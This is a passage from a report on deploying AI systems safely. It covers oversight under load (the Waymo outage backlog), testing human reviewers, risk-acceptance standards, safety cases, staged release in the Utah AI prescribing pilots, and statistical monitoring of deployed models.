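|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group measurably lost skill. The less experienced doctors found more with AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, they had no lasting gain either.

The Norwegian trial is the stronger of the two because it followed the same doctors through each phase, but it doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The Polish doctors still had AI on other days and may have come to rely on it, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew it was gone. A hospital can track the same figure for its own staff by scheduling some examinations without AI, which also keeps staff in practice.

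### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark, and cellular networks went down too, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). At some point between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area.

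Waymo's software could already handle a dark traffic light by treating it as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car asked a remote worker to confirm that it could go, then waited for the answer. The outage caused a spike in these requests, which led to a backlog, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

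Fortune described cars stopping in the middle of intersections while other drivers swerved around them. One resident counted five Waymo cars at the junction outside his apartment. City officials later cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to Wang's report from a city hearing, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). A video at the hearing showed fire trucks and buses stuck behind the cars. Waymo told the state regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo was also late to answer its telephone line for emergency crews, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county's transportation authority (SFCTA). The surge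 delayed both the cars' requests and the emergency crews' calls.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, told its cars to park, and brought them back to their depots in waves. It resumed on Sunday afternoon.

Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once, and argued that the company should have suspended service as soon as the cars began having trouble. He warned that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

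Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, focused more on staffing. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal rules on remote operations, including backup capacity for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman wanted robotaxi companies to be required to get further permits once their fleets pass a certain size.

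Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller outages. It said it would now send its cars information about which areas had lost power, so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency procedures, and it apologised at the city hearing.

Waymo's remedy reduces the number of requests, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that the cars sent more requests than they needed to. But each confirmation that Waymo removes is also one less check. The remedy also doesn't cover emergencies that raise a different question, such as whether a cracked bridge is safe, so Koopman's and Cummings's proposals are still needed. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* raises further possibilities, including poor systems for deciding which request to answer first. The order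 mattered because some robotaxis were blocking others, and answering the car at the front of a jam can free the cars behind it.

During the San Francisco floods of 18 November 2026, Waymo came closer to what Koopman had recommended. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, the company tracked the storm in advance, reduced its fleet, and paused service at around 11 a.m. Some cars still got stuck, but fewer were on the road.

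### How a backlog grows

Invented numbers show how suddenly this kind of oversight can collapse. A company has 1,000 cars. Each asks for help once an hour, and each request takes a remote worker one minute. That makes

1,000 / 60 ≈ 16.7 requests a minute

The company has 25 remote workers on duty at a time, who together can answer 25 requests a minute. If requests arrive at random, only about 4% have to wait, so the company's reports look excellent.

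Then the power fails and requests rise fivefold, to 83.3 a minute. The backlog grows by

83.3 − 25 ≈ 58 requests a minute

The backlog's growth slows because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. The backlog levels off when the cars still driving make only as many requests as the staff can answer. At five requests an hour each, that happens when 300 cars are still driving. The other 700 are stopped, and each new request waits about 28 minutes. About 640 cars are already stopped after half an hour.

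The company could prevent this with at least 84 workers, 70% fewer requests, or no more than 300 cars on the road. Extra workers are expensive to keep idle and slow to call in. Reducing requests means trusting the software more on a day when conditions are unusual. Withdrawing cars is the most dependable choice if the company does it early, since a car stuck in a jam cannot drive itself back to the depot.

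Even these are optimistic estimates, because they are based on one-minute answers, and in an emergency a worker may need longer to understand what the car's cameras show. If each answer takes two minutes, 25 workers can handle only 12.5 requests a minute, fewer than the cars make on an ordinary day.

A company running driverless cars has to plan for tow trucks and drivers as well as remote workers, because some stranded cars need more than remote help. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic in San Francisco's Presidio, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026).

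### Testing an override before relying on it

An operator should treat human oversight like any other safeguard and measure how often it fails.

**Planted errors** measure whether reviewers catch mistakes. The bank occasionally puts a decision it knows is wrong into an analyst's queue and records what she does. The decision must have no real effect, which Anthropic ensured by changing only the text its testers saw. The best examples are mistakes the system has actually made, since invented ones may be easier to spot. Planted errors should also be rare, because an analyst who finds three a day will be more alert than one who faces the real error rate.

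One planted error each working day gives about 60 in three months. If the analysts catch 48 of them, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval from 68% to 88%. The bank can use this figure in its deferral rule instead of a guess. It also needs a second person to recheck a sample of the rejected decisions, or it will reward analysts who reject everything.

Showing people the results of their work may help them fix more defects. Participants in the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier work had turned out. Practice could explain some of the improvement. Their alertness after a visible failure faded quickly, so the bank should spread its tests over the year instead of holding them all in one week.

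Drills test whether staff have the authority, time and skill to override an AI system, all at once. The bank could announce at two on a Sunday morning that its fraud model has gone wrong, and time how long the staff on duty take to switch to the older rules. This could show, before a real failure, that the only manager with the right password is asleep at that hour. Turning the AI system off for a whole afternoon shows whether staff can still do the work and how much of it they can handle.

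**Surge tests** show the workload at which oversight fails. The taxi company could replay recorded requests to its remote workers at two, three and then five times the normal rate, with planted errors among them. It would need to count the errors caught as well as the requests answered, because workers under pressure may keep up by approving everything.

The company can also use the results to decide when to withdraw cars. If it will tolerate a two-minute wait, its 25 workers can have at most 50 requests in the queue. In a fivefold surge the queue passes 50 in under a minute, too quickly for managers to confer, so the software has to start reducing the fleet by itself. That works only if the cars can find a safe place to stop without human help. The company should test this on a closed track with the cars' data connection switched off, since a power cut can take the phone network down too.

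## Deciding whether to deploy and how fast to expand

After deferral and human review, the bank's payment system still causes about 64 errors a day, down from 200. Someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough, including risks that testing could not measure, such as a scam nobody has seen yet. A team that has spent a year building the system is poorly suited to judge this. Under the US military's safety standard, the greater the remaining risk, the more senior the official who must accept it.

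### Three standards for acceptable risk

The most common standard for deployment is *better than current practice*. Under this standard, the operator deploys the system if they expect it to cause less harm than whatever it would replace.

*As low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), a standard from British safety law, requires the operator to add every available safeguard unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

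An *absolute limit* is a level of risk the operator will not exceed, whatever the benefits. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Between those levels, it expects risk to be reduced until it is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

These standards can lead to different decisions about the same system. Suppose the bank wants AI to approve large transfers, which its staff now approve using fixed rules. The AI makes fewer everyday mistakes than the staff, but it also works much faster, so a scam that fools it will empty more accounts before anyone notices. A cap on the total it can approve each hour would limit that loss but delay some transfers.

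| Option | Ordinary yearly cost | Extra cost of the worst event | Yearly chance of that event | Expected yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | €3 million | €30 million | 1% | €3.3 million |
| AI system | €1 million | €100 million | 1% | €2 million |
| AI system with a cap | €1.5 million | €35 million | 1% | €1.85 million |

If the bank only has to beat current practice, it can deploy the AI system without the cap and expect to save €1.3 million a year.

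Now suppose the board has set an absolute limit of one in 1,000 on the yearly chance of losing more than €50 million in one event. The uncapped system exceeds that limit tenfold, so the bank has to reject it.

Under ALARP, the bank must add the cap before deploying, because it costs €500,000 a year and reduces expected losses by €650,000 (1% of €65 million). A second review team that cost €4 million a year and halved the chance of the worst event would reduce expected losses by only another €175,000. The bank could reasonably decline to add the team because it would cost 23 times the benefit.

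The capped system passes all three standards, but this depends on the price of the cap. If the cap cost €10 million a year, ALARP would probably not require it, though the absolute limit would still rule out the uncapped system.

Comparing expected costs works well for losses the bank can absorb, because good years make up for bad ones. It fails for a loss that would close the bank, since no good years would follow. It also does not account for who bears the loss, and an operator with poor current practice can use it to set itself an easy target. ALARP covers only the safeguards somebody has thought of, and there is no agreed threshold for "grossly disproportionate". An absolute limit is partly arbitrary and can block a system that would do more good than harm. A sensible operator would set absolute limits for losses that it or its customers could not recover from, apply ALARP below them,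 and check the result against current practice.

The uncapped system's advantage also depends on the table's 1% figure for the chance of its worst event. If the true chance is above 2.3%, the system costs more than current practice. By the zero-failure bound, the bank would need about 130 years without such an event to rule out a chance that high.

### Choosing without a credible probability

Even if nobody can justify probabilities for the scenarios, the bank can still compare its options in each one. This table gives each option's total cost for a year in millions of euros. *Regret* is an option's cost minus that of the cheapest option in the same scenario.

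| Option | Fraud stays as it is | Familiar fraud quadruples | A new scam gets through | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current practice | 3 | 12 | 33 | 8 |
| AI system | 1 | 4 | 101 | 68 |
| AI system with a cap | 1.5 | 4.5 | 36.5 | 3.5 |

The capped system is never the cheapest option, but it never costs much more than the cheapest, so its maximum regret is the lowest of any option. An operator that picks the option with the lowest maximum regret is using the *minimax regret* rule, which doesn't require probabilities.

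The obvious objection is that the rule gives a far-fetched scenario as much weight as a likely one, so anyone can change the answer by adding a strange enough row of events. One way to handle this is to work out how likely the bad scenario would have to be to reverse the choice. Leave out the growth in familiar fraud, which favours AI anyway. The uncapped system saves €2 million in an ordinary year and loses an extra €68 million if a new scam gets through, so it is worse than current practice if the yearly chance of such a scam exceeds

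2 / (2 + 68) = 2.9%

For the capped system, the same calculation gives 1.5 / (1.5 + 3.5) = 30%. Fraud experts who disagree about whether the chance is above or below 3% may well all agree that it is below 30%. If they do, the bank can choose the capped system over current practice without settling on a number.

The bank should set the cap based on what it can afford to lose, because a cap derived from a forecast is only as good as the forecast. The whole comparison then depends on the cap covering every route by which the software can approve transfers. However, the bank can test a cap in an afternoon, while it can't determine by testing how likely a new kind of scam is.

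The bank also has reason to prefer choices it can reverse. It can switch back within an hour if it keeps the old rules running and the fraud staff in practice, but going back might take a year if it has dismissed the staff and let the old software lapse. Maintaining this fallback costs money every month, and managers will be tempted to cut it after a quiet year. Switching back also doesn't undo the harm already done.

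### RAND's argument against waiting

Waiting to deploy also carries risk, because current practice goes on doing harm in the meantime. The best-known version of this argument concerns driverless cars. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves that compares selling the cars once they are slightly safer than human drivers with waiting until they are nearly perfect. Selling early saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the near term in most of them.

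RAND illustrates this with two scenarios for the United States.

| | Sell early | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020, when 10% safer than human drivers | 2040, when nearly perfect |
| Cars are about 90% safer | By 2035 | From the start |
| Driverless cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years after going on sale | 30 years after going on sale |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

A 10% safety advantage at the start saves few lives by itself. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If driverless cars covered 1% of the miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 37 deaths a year. Almost all of the gain comes later, as more people buy the cars and the cars get safer. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, give this as their reason for modelling how adoption and safety change over time instead of only the starting point.

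The argument therefore depends on whether the cars need wide use to improve. RAND reasoned that they do, because they learn from miles on varied roads and small test fleets cover those miles too slowly. Waymo's record since then supports only the first of these reasons. Its software did learn on public roads, long before it was nearly perfect. But Waymo needed fewer than 4,000 cars, and no sales of barely safer cars to the public, to reach a rate of serious crashes about 95% below that of human drivers, at least on the surface streets of the cities it chose.

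The 10% threshold is also impractical because nobody could check in advance whether a fleet met it. A fleet with a death rate 10% below the human rate would have to drive roughly 32 billion miles, and be involved in about 310 deaths, to show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower. That distance is more than a hundred times what Waymo has driven. Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had reached a given level of safety before it was widely used.

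She also warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry, which might cause more deaths than any delay. She concluded that "the right answer is probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse had co-founded the robotics company Nuro and said this had not influenced the work.

Other operators should be careful in applying this argument, which is strongest when current practice kills people and the system improves through use. A bank that buys its model from a developer may get a better one next year whether or not it deploys the current one, so waiting costs it only the savings it would have made in the meantime.

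Companies make similar arguments in medicine. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Matt Pavelle, co-founder of the AI company Doctronic, said that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty in getting the prescription. If AI prescription renewals reached those patients, that would be a strong reason to deploy them quickly. But about three months into Doctronic's pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most benefits would be measured in later phases.

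### Safety cases and how they go wrong

Whichever standard an operator applies, it should write down why it believes the system meets it. A safety case does this with a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. The bank's main claim might be that the system is safe enough to approve card payments under €5,000 by existing customers while trained fraud staff are on duty. Several smaller claims would support it:

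- Analysts have found the important ways the system can fail. The evidence is their list of hazards and a record of who reviewed it.
- The system misjudges at most 2% of payments. The evidence is a silent trial.
- Staff catch 80% of the errors they review. The evidence is the planted-error test.
- The system cannot exceed its spending limit. The evidence is a series of attempts to make it do so.

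The argument then needs a reason why these claims are enough together, and this is often its weakest part. For example, the bank needs some reason to think that staff will catch the scams that the system misses.

Safety cases most often go wrong when their writers start by assuming that the system is safe. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. A safety case for the Nimrod had been completed the year before. In his official 2009 review, Charles Haddon-Cave found that its writers had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. They left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified, and they missed the design flaws that caused the fire. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have found those flaws.

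An AI team can produce a misleading safety case without being dishonest. If engineers test 20 situations, fix the three failures and include only the other 17 results, everything they report is true, but the reader doesn't learn about the failures. The team can reduce this risk by writing down before each test which result would stop the deployment. The operator can also pay someone outside the team to argue that the system is unsafe, and have the person who accepts the risk read that argument alongside the safety case.

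Sound evidence can also be about the wrong thing, such as last year's model or a different group of customers. Each piece of evidence should therefore be labelled with the model version and conditions it applies to, so that the operator can see which claims are no longer supported after an update.

Finally, the argument itself may be mistaken, and a very low estimate of risk usually leaves this out. Suppose the safety case puts the yearly chance of a disastrous loss at one in 10,000. If there is a 1% chance that a key assumption is false, and the chance of disaster would then be one in ten, the real figure is

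0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0011

This is about one in 900, and almost all of it comes from the chance that an assumption is wrong. More testing under the same assumption would hardly change the result.

### Staged release and the Utah prescribing pilots

In a staged release, the operator starts with a few cases and adds more each time the system meets a set of conditions, often called a gate. Starting small means fewer people are harmed if the safety case is wrong.

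In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). The ODD is narrow. The system treats only adults whose acne is not severe, and prescribes only creams and other topical products (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*). It works from photographs of the face and a questionnaire, and can choose only from treatment plans approved in advance. The table gives the 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate if physicians find no errors.

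| Stage | What physicians do | Upper bound at the end of the stage |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 3% |
| Up to the 500th patient | Review every prescription afterwards | 0.6% |
| Later patients | Review a sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

Accounts of the sampling differ. ASCO AI in Oncology describes a weekly sample. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) quotes the company as saying the sample is 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a physician.

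#### What the gates measure

ABC News reports that, to move to the next stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The system could disagree with physicians on five of the first 100 patients and still meet the agreement requirement. The upper bound on its disagreement rate would then be about 10%, compared with 3% if there were no disagreements.

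A sample of 100 is also too small to apply a 95% threshold reliably. Nolla says clinicians agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. A system with a true agreement rate of 96% would fail the first gate about 21% of the time, while one with a true rate of 92% would pass about 18% of the time.

The condition on adverse events is a weak test of safety in the first stage, because physicians can stop a dangerous prescription before anyone uses it. Only the results from the next 400 patients show what happens when the system prescribes alone. If none of them is seriously harmed, the upper bound on the rate of serious harm is 0.75%. Some of those patients will have used their treatment for only a few weeks, so this bound does not cover harm that takes months to appear.

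A system can agree with physicians and still be wrong, and its agreement rate depends heavily on how agreement is counted. Doctronic's system, for example, renews existing prescriptions in Utah. When the pilot began in January 2026, the company said the system matched clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, according to Fortune (2026). Fierce Healthcare reports that in the pilot's first five months, the first physician to review a proposed renewal agreed with it 91% of the time, and either the first or a second physician agreed 97% of the time. If the required agreement rate were 95%, the system would fail if only the first physician's review counted but pass if agreement from either physician was enough.

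A third pilot, in which Legion Health's system renews psychiatric prescriptions, has stricter gates. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, the system must reach over 98% agreement in the first 250 cases and 99% in the next 1,000. Doctronic's results would fail the first gate by either count.

But a high threshold is hard to interpret when the physicians themselves disagree. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with Doctronic's system about as often as they agreed with one another. This is reassuring, though two physicians can both overlook the same drug interaction. Judging each disagreement by the harm it could have done would be better. Doctronic also did this, rating its cases from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk".

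Doctronic's own physicians supplied these results, and the state has since started an independent evaluation, following a dispute with its medical board. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members signed a letter of concern, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). They asked the state to suspend the pilot and complained that they had heard about it only after it began, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The state replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation. That was a good answer to the immediate danger to patients, but if the state had consulted the board before the pilot began, the board might have improved the list of medicines, from which the state later removed one drug.

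#### Rare harms and new kinds of patient

A gate at 500 patients can expose a system that is often wrong, but it reveals little about rare harms. If a treatment seriously harms one patient in 1,000, the chance that none of the first 500 suffers it is

0.999⁵⁰⁰ = 0.61

So the pilot would more likely than not finish its second stage with a clean record. If the company then treated 50,000 people, about 50 of them would be seriously harmed. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, raised a similar objection in Fortune to Doctronic's pilot, arguing that a small error rate can do real harm at scale.

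The bound also assumes that later patients resemble earlier ones. If 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin, and the system makes no errors with them, the upper bound for that group is about 6%, ten times the bound for everyone. The pilot gives no bound for kinds of patients missing from the first 500. This matters for a system that works from photographs, because skin conditions can look different on different skin.

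One remedy is to count each group separately. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), Doctronic's physicians must review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out, and the next 1,000 after it has gone out. Nolla could do the same for skin tones or age groups, though collecting enough cases from rare groups would take a long time. Separate counts also show how slowly evidence accumulates. Doctronic received 2,317 requests between January and September, but its AI completed fewer than 600, spread over many medicines.

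#### How fast to expand

The zero-failure bound gives a rough rule for the size of the next stage. After *n* cases without an error, the error rate could still be 3/n, so the next *m* cases could contain about

3m / n

errors. When Nolla goes from 100 patients to the next 400, that is up to 12. If it went from 500 patients to the next 50,000, it would be up to 300. An operator that can tolerate 12 errors of a certain kind should therefore make each stage about four times the total so far, which here would mean 2,000 patients after the first 500, and then 10,000. For errors that kill, 12 is far too many, so the operator has to limit the harm in some other way, as Nolla does by leaving out oral medicines. It should also wait between stages for as long as the harm takes to appear.

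The rule applies only while the system stays the same, and success creates pressure to change it. In a commentary on the pilot, summarised by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to an accepted tool with much less scrutiny than it faced at the start. Doctronic's results already suggest one such change, which is to make the system less cautious. The system passed 28% of requests to a physician, and physicians judged 31% of those escalations too cautious. In its data sheet on these results, the state wrote that it was in no hurry to see the system become less cautious, but the company later told Fierce Healthcare that it could tune the system to approve more. The added approvals would come from requests that the system now escalates, and its record on easier requests is a poor guide to how well it would handle them. Doctronic should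 send those new approvals back through the first stage, with a physician checking each one before the patient gets the medicine.

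## Monitoring the system in use and responding when it fails

Each gate in a staged release tests the system as it is at the time. Afterwards, customers, criminals and staff change their habits, and developers change the software. The operator therefore has to keep measuring the system's performance after the last gate and decide in advance how to respond if the results get worse.

### What to watch

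The bank's payment system produces five kinds of signal, and the fastest ones contain the least information about errors.

| Signal | How soon it arrives | What a change can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as amounts and locations | Minutes | The mix of payments is different, or a data feed has broken | Concept shift, when familiar-looking payments become fraudulent |
| Outputs, such as the share of payments blocked | Minutes | The system is behaving differently | Whether the new behaviour is wrong |
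| Overrides by staff | Hours | Staff disagree with the system more often | Errors that staff miss too |
| Near misses, such as refunds stopped by the spending limit | Hours or days | A safeguard is stopping more errors than before | Errors within the limits |
| Outcomes, such as confirmed fraud | Weeks | The real error rate | Errors nobody reports |

Overrides are the hardest of these to interpret. If they fall by half, the system may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. The planted errors described earlier can show which has happened.

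Monitoring a system and responding to its failures both require good records. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) describes a hospital system that logs the inputs, outputs, time and model version for every image, along with what the clinician did. The paper also requires a label for each model that states its intended use, its known failures and the date of its last revalidation. The model version is easy to leave out of a log, but an investigator will probably need it first.

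The developer and the operator each hold part of the evidence. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) proposes that developers track drift and stability while hospitals track whether the product is safe in their own workflow. It warns that data often stay inside one organisation. If a fault appears once a year at each of 50 hospitals, it looks like chance to each hospital unless someone combines the reports.

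Many failures trigger no alarm. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 publicly documented AI failures and called 53% silent, meaning that people discovered them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, weeks or months later. In one case, Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could claim a discount after his trip, under a policy that did not exist. The sample is small and comes largely from court papers and regulatory filings, so the 53% is not an estimate for AI systems in general. Even so, customer complaints are clearly worth monitoring.

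### Tests for distribution shift

A shift test compares recent inputs with a reference period. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a common choice for a single variable, finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. For example, if 40% of last year's payments were under €20 and 43% of this week's are, the gap at €20 is three percentage points. With *n* payments in each period, the test raises an alarm at the 5% level if the largest gap exceeds about

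1.36 × √(2/n)

The gap has to reach 19 percentage points to trigger an alarm when each period has 100 payments, but only 1.9 points when each has 10,000. A busy bank will therefore get alarms about differences too small to matter, so it should set a minimum size of shift to investigate as well as a significance level.

Testing more inputs produces more false alarms. If the bank tests 50 inputs every day at the 5% level, it should expect two or three false alarms a day, and staff will soon ignore them. At the 0.1% level, it would get one about every 20 days, but real shifts would have to be larger or last longer to be detected.

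A genuine shift can also be harmless. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider, uses a model to predict which chronic patients are likely to need hospital treatment. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), its monitor detected a change in the recorded values of one blood test in mid-2023. Researchers reran the model on data up to September 2024, with and without a correction for the change. They concluded that such a shift could have affected the predictions if the model had given that test more weight. Rerunning the model this way is a good first response to any input alarm because it shows within hours whether decisions would change.

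Missing a real decline in performance is worse than raising a false alarm. In a simulation reported in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026), a classifier's precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the monitors that used only unlabelled data reliably detected the drop. Input tests can give early warning of some problems, but confirming that the error rate has stayed low requires checking predictions against actual outcomes.

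### How long it takes to detect a doubled error rate

Suppose the payment system's error rate rises from 2% to 4%. The bank checks a random sample of payments and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise (the *power* of the test), with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of checked payments it needs is

n = [(1.645 √(0.02 × 0.98) + 0.842 √(0.04 × 0.96)) / (0.04 − 0.02)]² ≈ 390

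The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the numbers of standard deviations that leave 5% and 20% of a normal distribution in one tail. The bank expects about eight errors in 390 payments at the old rate and 16 at the new one, and it raises the alarm at 13.

If staff check five payments a day, the sample takes 78 days. If it also takes 30 days to learn whether a payment was fraudulent, the bank gets its answer after 108 days. At 10,000 payments a day, the system will have made 21,600 extra errors by then.

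| Daily checks | Days to collect the sample | Days until the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 at random | 78 | 108 |
| 20 at random | 20 | 50 |
| 100 at random | 4 | 34 |
| 5 targeted (1 doubtful, 4 confident) | 32 | 62 |

Increasing the checks from five to 20 saves 58 days, but increasing them from 20 to 100 saves only another 16, because the wait for outcomes stays the same. After that, the bank would gain more from learning of fraud sooner, perhaps by asking customers to confirm unusual payments the next day.

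The last row groups payments by the system's confidence. In the earlier deferral example, the 1,000 most doubtful payments contained 190 of the day's 200 errors, an error rate of 19%, while the other 9,000 had a rate of 0.11%. A jump in either group's rate is easier to detect than a rise from 2% to 4% across all payments. After 32 days the bank has checked 32 doubtful payments and 128 confident ones, and it raises the alarm at 11 errors among the doubtful or two among the confident. The false-alarm rate is about 4%. The chance of detecting the extra errors is between 75% and 80% if they all fall in one group, but about 63% if they split evenly.

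Using all five checks on doubtful payments would be a mistake, because the sample would then never include a new scam that the system approves with high confidence.

Software can check far more cases than people can. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) reports that radiologists often resist verifying an AI tool's results by hand, and instead used several language models together to check a tool that flags bleeding in the brain. Such a checker also makes mistakes. If it catches 90% of errors but marks 3% of correct decisions as wrong, the measured error rate rises only from 4.7% to 6.5% when the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%. The operator then needs about 1,000 cases to detect the change, instead of the 390 needed with a checker that makes no mistakes. That is no obstacle if the checker can process thousands of cases a day. However, a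 change in the checker can affect the measured error rate in the same way as a change in the system, so people still need to recheck a few of the checker's verdicts.

### Control charts and cumulative sums

The calculation above describes a single test. A bank that runs a monthly test with a 5% false-alarm rate has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, so continuous monitoring needs a different design.

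A *control chart* plots the error count for each period against fixed limits, traditionally three standard deviations from the average. With 150 checked payments a month, the bank expects three errors, with a standard deviation of about 1.7, so the chart raises an alarm at nine. False alarms occur about once in 25 years. But if the error rate doubles, each month has only a 15% chance of reaching nine errors, so an alarm takes nearly seven months on average. Each month's count starts from zero, so six slightly bad months in a row don't trigger an alarm.

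A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) carries the evidence forward. After each checked payment, the bank updates a running total:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 0.029)

Here xₜ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct decision. The constant 0.029 lies between the two error rates, so the total keeps falling back to zero when the rate is 2% and climbs when it is 4%. If the bank raises the alarm when the total reaches 5, it detects the doubled rate after about 71 days of checks on average and gets a false alarm about every three and a half years. Lowering the threshold to 4 shortens average detection to about 54 days but produces a false alarm about every year and a half. The 30-day wait for outcomes adds to both detection times.

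This comparison makes the cumulative sum look better than it is, because the control chart had a much stricter limit. If the control chart raised its alarm at seven errors instead of nine, it would take about 76 days, with a false alarm about every two and a half years. The cumulative sum still does slightly better on both measures, but here the choice of threshold matters much more than the choice of chart.

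Thresholds also don't transfer well from one place to another. *KAISEN* (2026) tested a drift monitor for clinical risk models by introducing 48 artificial shifts. The monitor detected 40, after about 3,000 patients on average, and raised 27 false alarms. All the false alarms came from one of the three patient cohorts, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The same threshold was therefore too sensitive for one cohort and not sensitive enough for another. In a second test with a higher threshold, the false alarms disappeared but detection took about four times as long. A hospital should run a new monitor on its own past data before choosing a threshold.

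### Late outcomes and outcomes the system has changed

Some outcomes take much longer than 30 days. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* compared different delays in learning outcomes. When outcomes were available immediately, a monitor that tracked precision raised the alarm soon after the decline began. Waiting a week for outcomes delayed the alarm by several simulation steps. With the months or years that mental-health outcomes can take, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* therefore argues for testing a model against simulated shifts before deployment. Such testing can identify a weakness early, but it can't show whether the shift has happened.

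Delays in confirming fraud can also make a failing system look good. If the bank counts only fraud confirmed so far, last week's payments will tend to seem safer than last year's. It should compare payments at the same age, for example by counting the fraud confirmed within 30 days of each payment.

A system's warnings can also distort the records used to monitor it, because people act on them and change the outcomes. Suppose a hospital's model issues 100 sepsis warnings, and 40 of the patients would develop sepsis without treatment. Doctors respond to the warnings and prevent half of these cases. The records now show 20 cases of sepsis and 80 apparent false alarms, so successful treatment has lowered the measured precision from 40% to 20%. A model retrained on these records may learn to rate such patients as low risk.

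To measure the model's accuracy, the hospital needs some cases in which the warning had no effect. It could withhold some warnings at random, but few hospitals would accept this once they believe that the warnings save lives. It could instead introduce the model ward by ward, so that some wards run it silently for a while, or record which patients received treatment because of a warning and analyse them separately. A bank can measure accuracy more easily by approving a small random share of the small payments its system would otherwise block, finding out how many were fraudulent, and accepting the losses.

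### What monitoring of medical AI has found

US recall data provide the broadest view of medical AI after approval. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) examined 950 devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration, nearly all through a route that does not require prospective tests on people. Sixty of the devices were recalled a total of 182 times, 109 of them because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by that route. At the end of the study, 108 recalls were still unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

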